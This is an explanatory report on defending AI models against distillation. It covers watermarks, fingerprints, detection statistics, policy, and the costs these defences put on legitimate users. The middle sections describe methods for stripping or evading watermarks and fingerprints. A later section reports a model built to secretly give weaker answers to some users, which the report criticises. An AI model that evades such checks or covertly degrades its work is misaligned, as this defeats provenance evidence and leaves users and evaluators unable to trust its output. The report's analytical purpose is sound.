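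The number of accounts needed might become an obstacle before the money did. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of every kind. An attacker who needed 1.5 million accounts in three months would have to open them about twice as fast as Anthropic was banning them.

Expensive accounts also do the most harm to attackers whom caps miss. Moonshot's relay collected only about 56 answers from each account in ten days. At $10 an account, that adds 18 cents to the cost of each answer, compared with less than a tenth of a cent in the first row of the table. At $100, it adds $1.79. A relay can spread the cost over more answers by keeping its accounts for months, which it may well manage because each one carries so little traffic. But an attacker who sends fewer queries from each account to avoid notice needs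 more identities, so identity checks are one of the few defences that work better when a campaign spreads its queries thinly.

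## What can a watermark do once a model has been copied?

A watermark does not stop queries or shorten the exposure window, and a student model learns about as much from marked answers as from unmarked ones. In *TextSeal* (2026), the base student scored 64.5% on GSM8K. Training on a teacher's unmarked reasoning traces raised the score to 78.8%, and training on the same number of marked traces raised it to between 77.7% and 81.0%, depending on the kind of mark.

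A watermark gives the provider only evidence that its model was copied. It can therefore prevent extraction only when a laboratory decides not to copy a model because it expects the copying to be proved and punished.

### Secret answers to a few queries

The first watermarks for models were secret question-and-answer pairs. An owner might train an image classifier to label any picture with a small white square in the corner as a ship, and treat a suspect model that does the same as a probable copy. This works against someone who steals the model's files but fails against extraction, because the attacker never submits a picture with the square, so the extracted copy never learns to label it a ship.

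In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to represent marked and ordinary pictures with the same internal features, so that a student copying the ordinary behaviour would also pick up some of the secret behaviour. Copies gave the secret answer to more than 38% of marked inputs on average, compared with less than 10% for earlier methods. That let the owner claim a copy with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. The watermark lowered the original model's accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average.

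*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) puts the watermark in the answers to the attacker's queries. For each input, the provider computes a hash with a secret key and returns a wrong category if the result falls below a threshold. If the threshold selects 0.5% of inputs, a customer who sends 10,000 gets about 50 wrong answers. The same input always gets the same answer, so repeating a query doesn't reveal whether its answer is wrong. A model trained on these answers memorises the mistakes, and the provider can later send the same 50 inputs to a suspect model. An independent model would almost never make the same mistakes. Since the provider knows who submitted each input, the mistakes also identify the customer.

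DAWN assumes that the attacker doesn't know the right answer. This assumption is reasonable for someone labelling obscure photographs, but not for a laboratory that checks the mathematics and code it collects.

### A preference for certain words

Language models allow a subtler mark, because they often choose between words that would work equally well. In the best-known scheme, software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to pick a subset of the vocabulary, then makes the tokens in it slightly more probable. The subset changes with the preceding words, so readers see no pattern. Someone with the key can recompute each subset and count how often the chosen token belongs to it.

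Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a related method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When Claude could write either "overcast" or "grey", a key and a few preceding words determine the choice instead of a random number generator. Neither word becomes more likely overall. Anthropic found no effect on quality in its own tests. It also cites a trial in which users rated marked and unmarked Gemini answers about equally.

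Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student can inherit such a preference from its training text. To test a suspect model, the provider collects text from it and calculates

z = (G − pT) / √(p(1 − p)T),

where T is the number of tokens, G is how many of them are favoured, and p is the share expected by chance. Suppose the key favours a quarter of the vocabulary (p = 0.25) and 2,650 of 10,000 tokens are favoured. An unmarked model would average 2,500, with a typical deviation of √1,875, or about 43. The excess of 150 gives z ≈ 3.5, which an unmarked model would reach in about one test out of 3,800. This probability is the p-value (a different quantity from the p in the formula). The score grows with the square root of T, so the same 26.5% share in 100,000 tokens would give a z of about 11.

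The formula treats every token as separate evidence, which can produce false positives. Sander and colleagues prompted models with marked text, and the models reused phrases from the prompts. Even after counting each phrase only once, they got average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on marked text. When they also left out phrases from the prompts, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

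A valid high score shows that the suspect model's word choices depend on the key, which is hard to explain unless some of its training text carried the mark. It doesn't show who collected that text, whether they had permission, or how much the model learned from it. Anthropic's mark contains no information about the user, so it can't be traced to an account, unlike DAWN's mistakes.

### Access to the suspect model

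A provider can't test a model that the copier keeps for internal use. If the copier sells access through an API, the provider can test the API's output. If the copier publishes the model's files, the provider can also see the probability of every token. Sander and colleagues trained student models on 100,000 instructions and answers, varying the share of watermarked text. The table gives the smallest watermarked share that produced a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

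| Access to the suspect | Provider has the answers the attacker collected | Provider doesn't have them |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | 1% | 5% |
| API only | 1% | 10% |

Detecting an extraction campaign while it is under way therefore helps with the later watermark test. A provider that has identified the extractor's accounts and kept the answers it sent them can prompt the suspect model with the same questions and detect a much fainter watermark.

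Timing limits what Anthropic can prove with its watermark about the campaigns it has disclosed. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the European Union from 2 August 2026 mark their text from the start. The campaigns with published dates ran until July, so the answers that laboratories saved during them should carry no such mark. Coding was also one of the skills the laboratories wanted most, and Anthropic says code generally contains less of the mark than other text because replacing one term with another often breaks a program.

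### Removing the mark

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested three ways to remove a watermark that a student model had inherited. They trained the student, Llama-7b, on 200,000 watermarked questions and answers from a larger model.

The simplest way to remove the watermark is to have another model paraphrase the training data. A more targeted method identifies the words the key favours, then paraphrases the data while avoiding them. A third method makes the favoured words less probable whenever the student model generates text, without changing the training data.

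To find the favoured words without the key, Pan and colleagues compared the student's predictions before and after training, across many passages ending in the same word. Changes that came from what the student had learned about each subject varied between passages and mostly averaged out. The preference left by the watermark remained because it depended only on the last word or two.

The table shows results for a scheme in which the favoured words depend on one preceding token. The p-values come from 30,000 tokens of the student's text. MT-Bench is a test of conversation scored out of 10, on which the student scored 2.64 before training.

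| Attacker's method | p-value | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Correcting the student's output | 0.012 | 4.02 |

Targeted paraphrasing removed the watermark but also most of what the student model had gained. Correcting the output kept the gain and took 3.6 hours to prepare, compared with 37.1 hours for targeted paraphrasing.

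Correcting the output seems to leave some of the mark in place, although Pan and colleagues conclude that it removes the mark thoroughly. Their p-value fell from 0.099 with 10,000 tokens to 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000, as the z formula predicts for a faint mark. At that rate, 300,000 tokens would give a z of about 7, which is strong evidence. An attacker could apply a stronger correction, though this might reduce quality. The correction also works only while the attacker controls how the model runs. If a laboratory publishes the model's files, anyone can run the model without the correction.

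Some watermarks barely transfer to the student. With one million tokens of text, Pan and colleagues found overwhelming evidence of the mark when the favoured words depended on one preceding token, a p-value of about 10⁻²³ with two, and no significant evidence with three (p = 0.14). A longer context gives the student fewer chances to see each combination. SynthID-Text was already undetectable with two preceding tokens. Anthropic says only that its version uses "a few words", so a test of this kind might miss Claude's mark in a student.

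Copying several teachers also weakens the evidence. When half the training data came from each of two teachers with different kinds of watermark, one watermark's p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁹ and the other's from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. The laboratories accused in 2026 allegedly copied models from several American companies, each of which would have its own watermark key.

### A more sensitive test

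In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) look for the mark's effect on training instead of counting favoured words. They feed the suspect's text to a small model of their own and calculate how its parameters would have to change to make that text more probable. They do the same for the teacher's text, once under the real key and once under each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that text from unmarked models also produces, they check which key's changes best match the suspect's. If the real key is the best match of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

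The experiments used 1,200 student models for each of three versions of the watermark, with each student trained on only 1,900 mathematics traces. At a per-model false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test caught 79% of students when the watermark used the shortest context and 45% when it used the longest. Sander and colleagues' test caught 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The new test also worked on SynthID-Text, where it caught 78% of students even with the longest context.

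The test could still detect the mark after continued reinforcement learning, but not after ordinary training on unmarked reasoning traces. After that training, it flagged only 3% of students at a threshold where chance alone would flag 5%, and the students' mathematics scores had risen by 4.8 points. A laboratory might train this way without trying to hide anything. With the longest context, the test also did no better than chance when at most 10% of the traces carried the mark. That share was at most 190 traces, so a campaign that collected millions of marked answers might leave more evidence even if they made up a small share of the training data.

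The test's success also depends on the subject of the questions. It detected the watermark when student models were asked about mathematics similar to their training data, but rarely when they were asked about code or ordinary conversation. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out copying.

### Fingerprints and planted knowledge

A fingerprint is any distinctive behaviour that lets an owner recognise a model, and it need not involve individual words. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests one based on the semantic structure of answers. A student trained on 1,000 examples, only 50 of them GSM8K questions, showed the fingerprint on 57 of 100 mathematics questions, above the threshold of 22 for claiming ownership. The student showed no fingerprint on 100 general questions.

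*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reverses the idea behind antidistillation sampling by having the provider choose the words that leave the strongest recognisable trace in a student. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) extends marking to teachers that only grade. The provider adjusts the scores to steer the student towards answer forms and solution strategies that the provider can later recognise. This could matter for cases like DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader, where the student isn't trained on any marked text.

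Fingerprints often survive ordinary retraining, but a copier who deliberately tries to evade them is harder to catch. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed all ten recent schemes tested while keeping the models useful. In these attacks, the copier runs the suspect model and controls what it returns, as a laboratory with its own API would.

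Planted knowledge is another possible source of evidence. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes writing plausible passages about an invented entity and shows that models memorise the details. A model that knows those details has probably trained on the passages. The method suits publishers who want to protect a collection of documents, but a chatbot provider would have to put invented facts in its answers, where honest customers might believe them.

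*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a system that wastes an attacker's queries on true but useless knowledge, such as obsolete medical theories. The system scores each session for signs of extraction and, once the score is high enough, ends each answer with a passing mention of an obscure topic. If the attacker's software picks its next questions from the topics in earlier answers, it then follows a network of 1,500 such topics, each leading to three more.

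With 500 queries, the system lowered the student's average agreement with the original model on five tests from 44.0% to 37.8%. It flagged none of 8,242 legitimate queries, although these were benchmark questions and not real customers' conversations. When the attacker split the queries over 20 sessions, the reduction on medical questions shrank from 8.2 points to 1.1, too little to distinguish from chance. The system is a form of prevention because it lowers the useful share u of the answers, and it provides no proof of copying.

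### Innocent models that carry the mark

Customers publish what chatbots write, and other companies collect it from the web. A model can therefore inherit Claude's mark even if its developer never queried Claude. This will become more common because OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have also signed the European code on marking AI-generated content, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?*

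A strong mark in one specialised subject would be harder to dismiss as an accident than a faint mark across all subjects. A provider could distinguish copying from accident more clearly by using a separate key for accounts it suspects. Text marked with that key would seldom reach the public web, so finding the mark in a model would point to those accounts. The key would not help against a relay, whose customers may publish their answers like anyone else.

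Someone could also fake the evidence of copying. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) trained student models to write text with a teacher model's watermark, and warns that an attacker could use this to attribute harmful text to the teacher. The same method could put Claude's watermark into text that Claude never wrote, and a developer who trained on that text might then be wrongly suspected of copying Claude.

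Tests that use no watermark have a different problem, because models resemble one another for many reasons other than copying. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that with about 200 prompts, a model that didn't copy anything can still show a resemblance that is negligible but statistically significant. Its test therefore requires the resemblance to exceed a calibrated threshold on two separate sets of prompts, and must identify the same teacher both times.

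Testing more models also leads to more false accusations. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a provider that tests 1,000 innocent models should expect to accuse one of them. Chang and colleagues' test could lower the rate to one in a million with 999,999 decoy keys, but the teacher model answers 512 prompts under each key, so the provider would have to generate about 512 million answers.

### What deterrence requires

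A laboratory has reason to hold back only if

q × L > B,

where B is what it gains by copying, L is the penalty, and q is the probability that it pays the penalty. For a watermark, q is a product of several steps. Suppose the copier releases a testable model 80% of the time, the test finds the mark 45% of the time, and a proven case leads to a penalty 20% of the time. Then q is 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.2, or about 7%, and the penalty has to be about 14 times the gain. Only the 45% comes from an experiment, but the example shows why a better test alone may not deter anyone. A perfect test would raise q only to 16%.

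The provider also has to convince others, and its existing accusations rest on account metadata that outsiders can't see. A watermark could give a court or government independent evidence, but someone has to hold the key to run the test. In November 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported that most people still couldn't test for Claude's mark. It explained that laboratories guard their keys because publishing one would let attackers remove or forge the mark. Even a public detector that hides the key would let attackers check whether they had removed the mark, so a trusted examiner is probably a better choice for legal disputes.

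Breach of contract is the most direct basis for a claim, since extraction usually violates the provider's terms of service. But the customer on record may be a proxy operator using a false name, and a laboratory that bought saved conversations may never have accepted the terms. Anthropic also says its watermark has no bearing on who owns a text, so finding the mark wouldn't establish a property right.

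### Law and policy in 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires AI providers to mark generated content for transparency. Anthropic gives this requirement as its reason for marking Claude's text. Marking also produces evidence of copying as a by-product, but the requirement creates no penalty for distillation.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. It was addressed to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In a passage quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accuses foreign campaigns of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection". In the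 memorandum, the government promises to share information with American developers and help them detect extraction, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). On punishment, the government commits only to exploring measures with industry. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from a policy institute that favours intervention, argues that the memorandum needs specific accountability mechanisms and a link to rules on advanced chips.

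A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), goes further. The Next Web reports that a member introduced it on 15 April and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require assessments of extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible, and authorise sanctions against them. Sanctions could penalise a foreign company that ignores an American court, for example by cutting it off from American suppliers. In June, the president issued a memorandum directing senior defence and intelligence officials to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft and copying (Government Executive, 2026). This may make extraction harder, but it doesn't increase the penalty L.

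## What do these defences cost legitimate users?

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, and 1,000 of them are extraction attempts. Its classifier catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests. It therefore flags 950 extraction attempts and 999 legitimate requests, so about half of the flagged requests are legitimate.

The result depends heavily on how common extraction is. If s is the share of requests that are extraction, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate (both counted in requests), then

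innocent share of flags = f(1 − s) / [t s + f(1 − s)].

| Extraction as a share of requests | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 0.05% | 475 | 1,000 | 68% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes from row to row. A service that receives 100 million requests a day would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them whether or not it was under attack. If its defences make extractors give up, nearly every remaining flag is a mistake, and a penalty that seemed fair during an attack falls mostly on legitimate customers.

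### Charges for blocked requests

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging API customers for requests it refused before Claude had written anything (*Claude Platform*, 2026). On 24 September, it resumed charging for these refusals when the request might help someone cause biological harm, build a competing AI model or extract Claude's reasoning (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Refusals on cybersecurity grounds are still free if they come before any output.

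Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* makes no exception for requests blocked by mistake. A blocked request now counts against the customer's rate limit, which it did not under the June version.

A wrongly blocked request usually costs the customer little money. A request blocked at the start has no output, so the customer pays only for the input. At $4 per million input tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5, a 500-token question costs a fifth of a cent. If an agent resends a conversation of 500,000 tokens, a refusal could cost the customer $2, before any discount for cached text. If a defence wrongly blocked a random 0.1% of requests, a customer would waste about 0.1% of its spending on input.

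These mistakes affect some legitimate users more than others, though. Anthropic says refusals for reasoning extraction usually come from prompts that ask Claude to write its thinking into the answer, for example in a scratchpad section or a data field named "reasoning". Developers have long used such fields to improve answers or record why a program made a decision. A company that sorts complaints with a template like this could have every request refused. For 10,000 requests of 2,000 tokens each, it would pay $80 and get nothing back, and the interruption to its service would probably cost it far more.

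Automatic retries make this worse. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warned developers in June that resubmitting a refused request triggers the same refusal. Since September, each retry in the three categories has also cost money. For some categories the software can pass the request to another Claude model, and the customer then pays for both attempts. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for reasoning extraction, so the developer has to reword the prompt, and contact support if that fails.

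A provider could refund most accidental charges without reviewing each one, for example by charging only accounts whose blocked requests exceed 1% of their monthly traffic. A customer who has 0.1% of requests wrongly blocked at random would rarely pay. An extractor could stay within the limit only by sending, and paying for, 99 ordinary requests for every blocked attempt. The rule wouldn't help the company with the unlucky template, which would still need a person to review its case.

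### Software that edits conversations

Preserved thinking, which checks that Claude's earlier reasoning comes back with the surrounding conversation unchanged, creates work even for developers who aren't under suspicion. Clubic reports that several developers have had to modify their integrations.

Legitimate users edit conversations for ordinary reasons. An agent that works for hours builds up a long history, so its software replaces the older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. Other programs insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic thinks compaction on the customer's side is the most common reason integrations need to change. It offers its own compaction and a way to change tools without editing earlier messages, both in beta.

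Developers can put off rewriting their software by letting the API drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens. A coding agent that wrote 2,000 extra tokens on each of 10,000 turns a day would cost an extra $400 a day at Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens.

When developers delete personal data, such as a password or a patient's name, from a conversation, Anthropic tells them to also remove every reasoning block after the place where the data first appeared. Claude then has to continue without that reasoning.

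People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't need to change anything, so the work is left to developers who build their own tools, some of which compete with those apps. In return, these developers pay less, because unedited conversations make better use of cached prompts. On models with the account check, other accounts also can no longer use the reasoning in a leaked transcript.

### Reasoning that users pay for but can't read

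Hiding a model's reasoning affects every customer who would like to see it. Anthropic bills the tokens Claude spends on reasoning as output even when it doesn't return the text. If Opus 5.5 uses 5,000 tokens to reason and 500 to answer, the customer pays ten cents for text they can't read and one cent for the answer. They also can't check the reasoning token count themselves.

The missing text matters most when an answer is wrong. A developer wants to know whether the model misread the question, relied on a bad document or made an arithmetic error, because each problem needs a different fix. A summary may leave out the step where the error happened. Anthropic suggests asking Claude for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a list of the actions it took. Users can check the evidence and actions, but an explanation is less reliable because Claude writes it afterwards and it may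 not match the reasoning that led to the answer.

AWS's *Extended thinking* says that customers who need the full reasoning of Claude 4 models should contact their account team. This suits a large company better than a graduate student, who may not have an account team.

### Answers that get worse without notice

Unlike a refusal, a hidden safeguard can affect users without their knowledge. Claude Fable 5 had such a safeguard against building competing models when Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, but the company abandoned the secrecy within about two days.

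This safeguard targeted requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips, according to the original system card quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Extraction attempts did not trigger it. The hidden safeguard modified the prompt, steered the model's internal activity or slightly retrained the model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the program would have defaulted to a less capable model, but the original card says that Fable would not switch models; the revised version introduced switching.

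Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, and expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests, or at least 3% if they sent ten times the average. A false-positive rate averaged over all requests can hide the same kind of concentration.

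The case for hiding a safeguard is that attackers adapt to what they can see. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target and very few false positives. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. Secrecy may therefore reduce the number of legitimate users affected. But even if making a safeguard visible triples the number of false positives, it is still the better choice whenever a hidden false positive does more than three times as much harm as a visible one.

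Secretly degrading answers very likely harms legitimate users more than refusing their requests does. A customer who sees a refusal can reword the request or use another model within minutes. A customer who gets a deliberately poor answer may build on it for weeks, or give up on a good idea because the model made it look unworkable. Even customers whose answers were never altered can no longer be sure of that. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned". One reviewer, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered the restriction legitimate but the secrecy a serious mistake.

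Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document published with the model. Critics objected anyway, so a general warning that some answers may be worse doesn't seem to be enough. Telling customers which answers were altered would help them, but it would help an extractor just as much, because the extractor could discard those answers. A provider can avoid this problem by keeping the classifier's rules secret and announcing each refusal. Anthropic now visibly switches flagged requests for frontier development to another model on its apps, or gives a reason on the API.

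### Evaluators and safety researchers

Hidden changes especially harm people who measure models. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 500 tasks, of which it would normally solve 80%. If the provider secretly weakens its answers on 25 tasks, so that it solves only 40% of those, the overall score falls from 80% to 78%. Chance alone typically shifts a score on 500 tasks by about 1.8 points, so the researcher would have no reason to suspect anything. If the provider had openly refused the 25 tasks instead, the researcher could have reported them separately.

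Detectors can also flag evaluators as extractors, as Khilar found when legitimate accounts worked through a mathematics test. A provider that acted on such an alarm without investigating could ban a university group in the middle of a study.

Safety researchers have a harder problem, because some of them really do send extraction requests. Testing whether outsiders can recover a model's hidden reasoning requires trying to recover it. The researchers who showed in August 2026 that this was possible gave providers a reason to fix the weakness, but a classifier that judges only the request can't distinguish their attempts from those of a laboratory trying to copy the model. Other researchers need the reasoning itself, to study whether a model's written thoughts reveal what it is about to do. Some outside experts already contribute to this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes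 findings from the UK's AI Security Institute on how well Claude's reasoning can be monitored.

The obvious remedy is to exempt verified researchers. Anthropic already offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes, such as the one for cybersecurity. A similar scheme for evaluators could record which accounts will run which tests and when, so that staff can dismiss the resulting alarms. Limiting the number of requests would keep the exemption from becoming an easy way to extract a model.

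Educational accounts, start-up accounts and security research programmes attract fraud. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Anthropic has tightened its checks on all three. Honest students and new companies now face more checks than an established firm with a long payment history.

### Privacy when a provider pools its traffic

A provider that looks for coordinated accounts has to examine everyone's queries, including those of customers who will never come under suspicion.

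The provider may not need to keep the text. Khilar's monitor needs only the average and spread of past fingerprints to judge whether an account's fingerprint is unusual. The provider could calculate these and delete the questions. Some privacy would still be lost, since a fingerprint reveals roughly what an account asks about, and staff would probably want to read some conversations before banning a group. Detection by payment details or the timing of requests is less intrusive in this respect because it doesn't involve the content.

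Some organisations can't let a provider store their data. A hospital or law firm, for example, may want an agreement that the provider keeps no data after answering. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and allows exceptions only with its express authorisation. The release notes don't link this rule to distillation, but a provider that kept nothing could not compare this week's traffic with last month's.

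### People whom the rules exclude

Identity checks and regional bans also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A regional ban excludes every honest user in a country where the provider refuses to sell. It also excludes a company outside China that has a majority Chinese owner, even if the company has no interest in training models. An appeal can't help these users, because the provider applied the rule correctly.

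Identity checks exclude fewer people, but they affect some users more than others. Anthropic's refusal of digital IDs excludes people who have no physical document to hand. Under OpenAI's limit of one organisation per person, a consultant who sets up systems for two companies can't verify both. These users can often still get access by using another document or asking a colleague to verify the account, whereas people in an excluded region have no legitimate alternative.

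### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations. It received 398,000 appeals in that time and reversed 42,000 bans. For the second half of 2025, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites the company's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
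|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

(The percentages are approximate, since some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.)

Bans rose about eightfold and reversals about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic may have banned accounts more carelessly, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Neither the 0.37% nor the 10.6% is a false-positive rate, because most people running fraudulent accounts presumably don't bother to appeal, and some innocent people give up or never see the form. If the people who didn't appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably much lower, but we can't tell from these figures how much lower, or how many of the bans were related to extraction.

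To appeal, a banned user has to log in and fill out a form. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that replies are taking longer than normal. The user can usually export their data in the meantime, although this may be restricted depending on the violation. A two-week delay would be a nuisance to someone who uses Claude for letters, but it may do more harm than the mistaken ban itself to a company whose product depends on Claude.

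A ban can also affect others in the suspect's organisation. A member whose own account is in good standing may log in to find the whole organisation on hold, and can then ask for a review. Businesses that resell access are especially exposed, because one customer's extraction could cut off service to all the others. Since 20 October 2026, resellers have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, so that it can restrict that customer alone. The reseller can then see that Anthropic has acted and inform the customer. This is much fairer than banning everyone, but identifying customers also lets Anthropic follow one person's requests over time.

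### Revenue

Providers bear part of the cost. The Tribune reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue in its fight against distillation, as well as the trillions of tokens of traffic already mentioned. At Opus 5.5's prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million if all were input and $20 million if all were output. Several trillion would be worth tens of millions of dollars, less than the "low hundreds of millions" that an Anthropic executive attributed to the ban on Chinese-owned companies. This estimate is rough because the traffic went to various models and cached text is cheaper.

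That money came from extractors, so it is of little use in estimating what a provider loses by refusing legitimate requests. If a provider wrongly refuses 0.1% of requests, it directly loses at most about 0.1% of its sales. The larger risk is that a customer whose software stops working moves all its business to a competitor. Charging for blocked requests gives a provider less reason to care about each mistake, since it earns a little from each wrongly blocked request.

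The table compares the defences by whom they affect, whether those people can tell, and what they can do about it. Where providers' practices differ, it describes Anthropic's.

| Defence | Who bears the cost | Can they tell? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-time blocking | Users whose prompts resemble extraction | Yes, usually with a category | Reword the prompt or contact support |
| Charges for blocked requests | The same users, especially if their software retries | Yes, from the usage record | Contact support; no exception for mistakes |
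| Preserved thinking | Developers whose software edits conversations | Yes, from an error or a list of dropped blocks | Change the software |
| Hidden reasoning | Anyone who needs to check or debug an answer | Yes, but not what is missing | Summaries; full text for some customers on request |
| Secretly weakened answers | Anyone wrongly suspected, and researchers who rely on the results | No | None until someone notices |
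| Traffic monitoring | All users, through lost privacy; evaluators, through false alarms | Rarely, until the provider acts | Shorter retention; advance notice of tests |
| Query caps | Heavy users | Yes | Buy more use, where the plan allows it |
| Account bans | The account holder, sometimes a whole organisation | Yes, at login | Appeal or request a review |
| Identity checks | People without accepted documents | Yes | Another document or another person |
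| Regional bans | Everyone in the region, and companies owned from there | Yes | None |
| Watermarking | All users, though tests found no loss of quality | No | Little to remedy |
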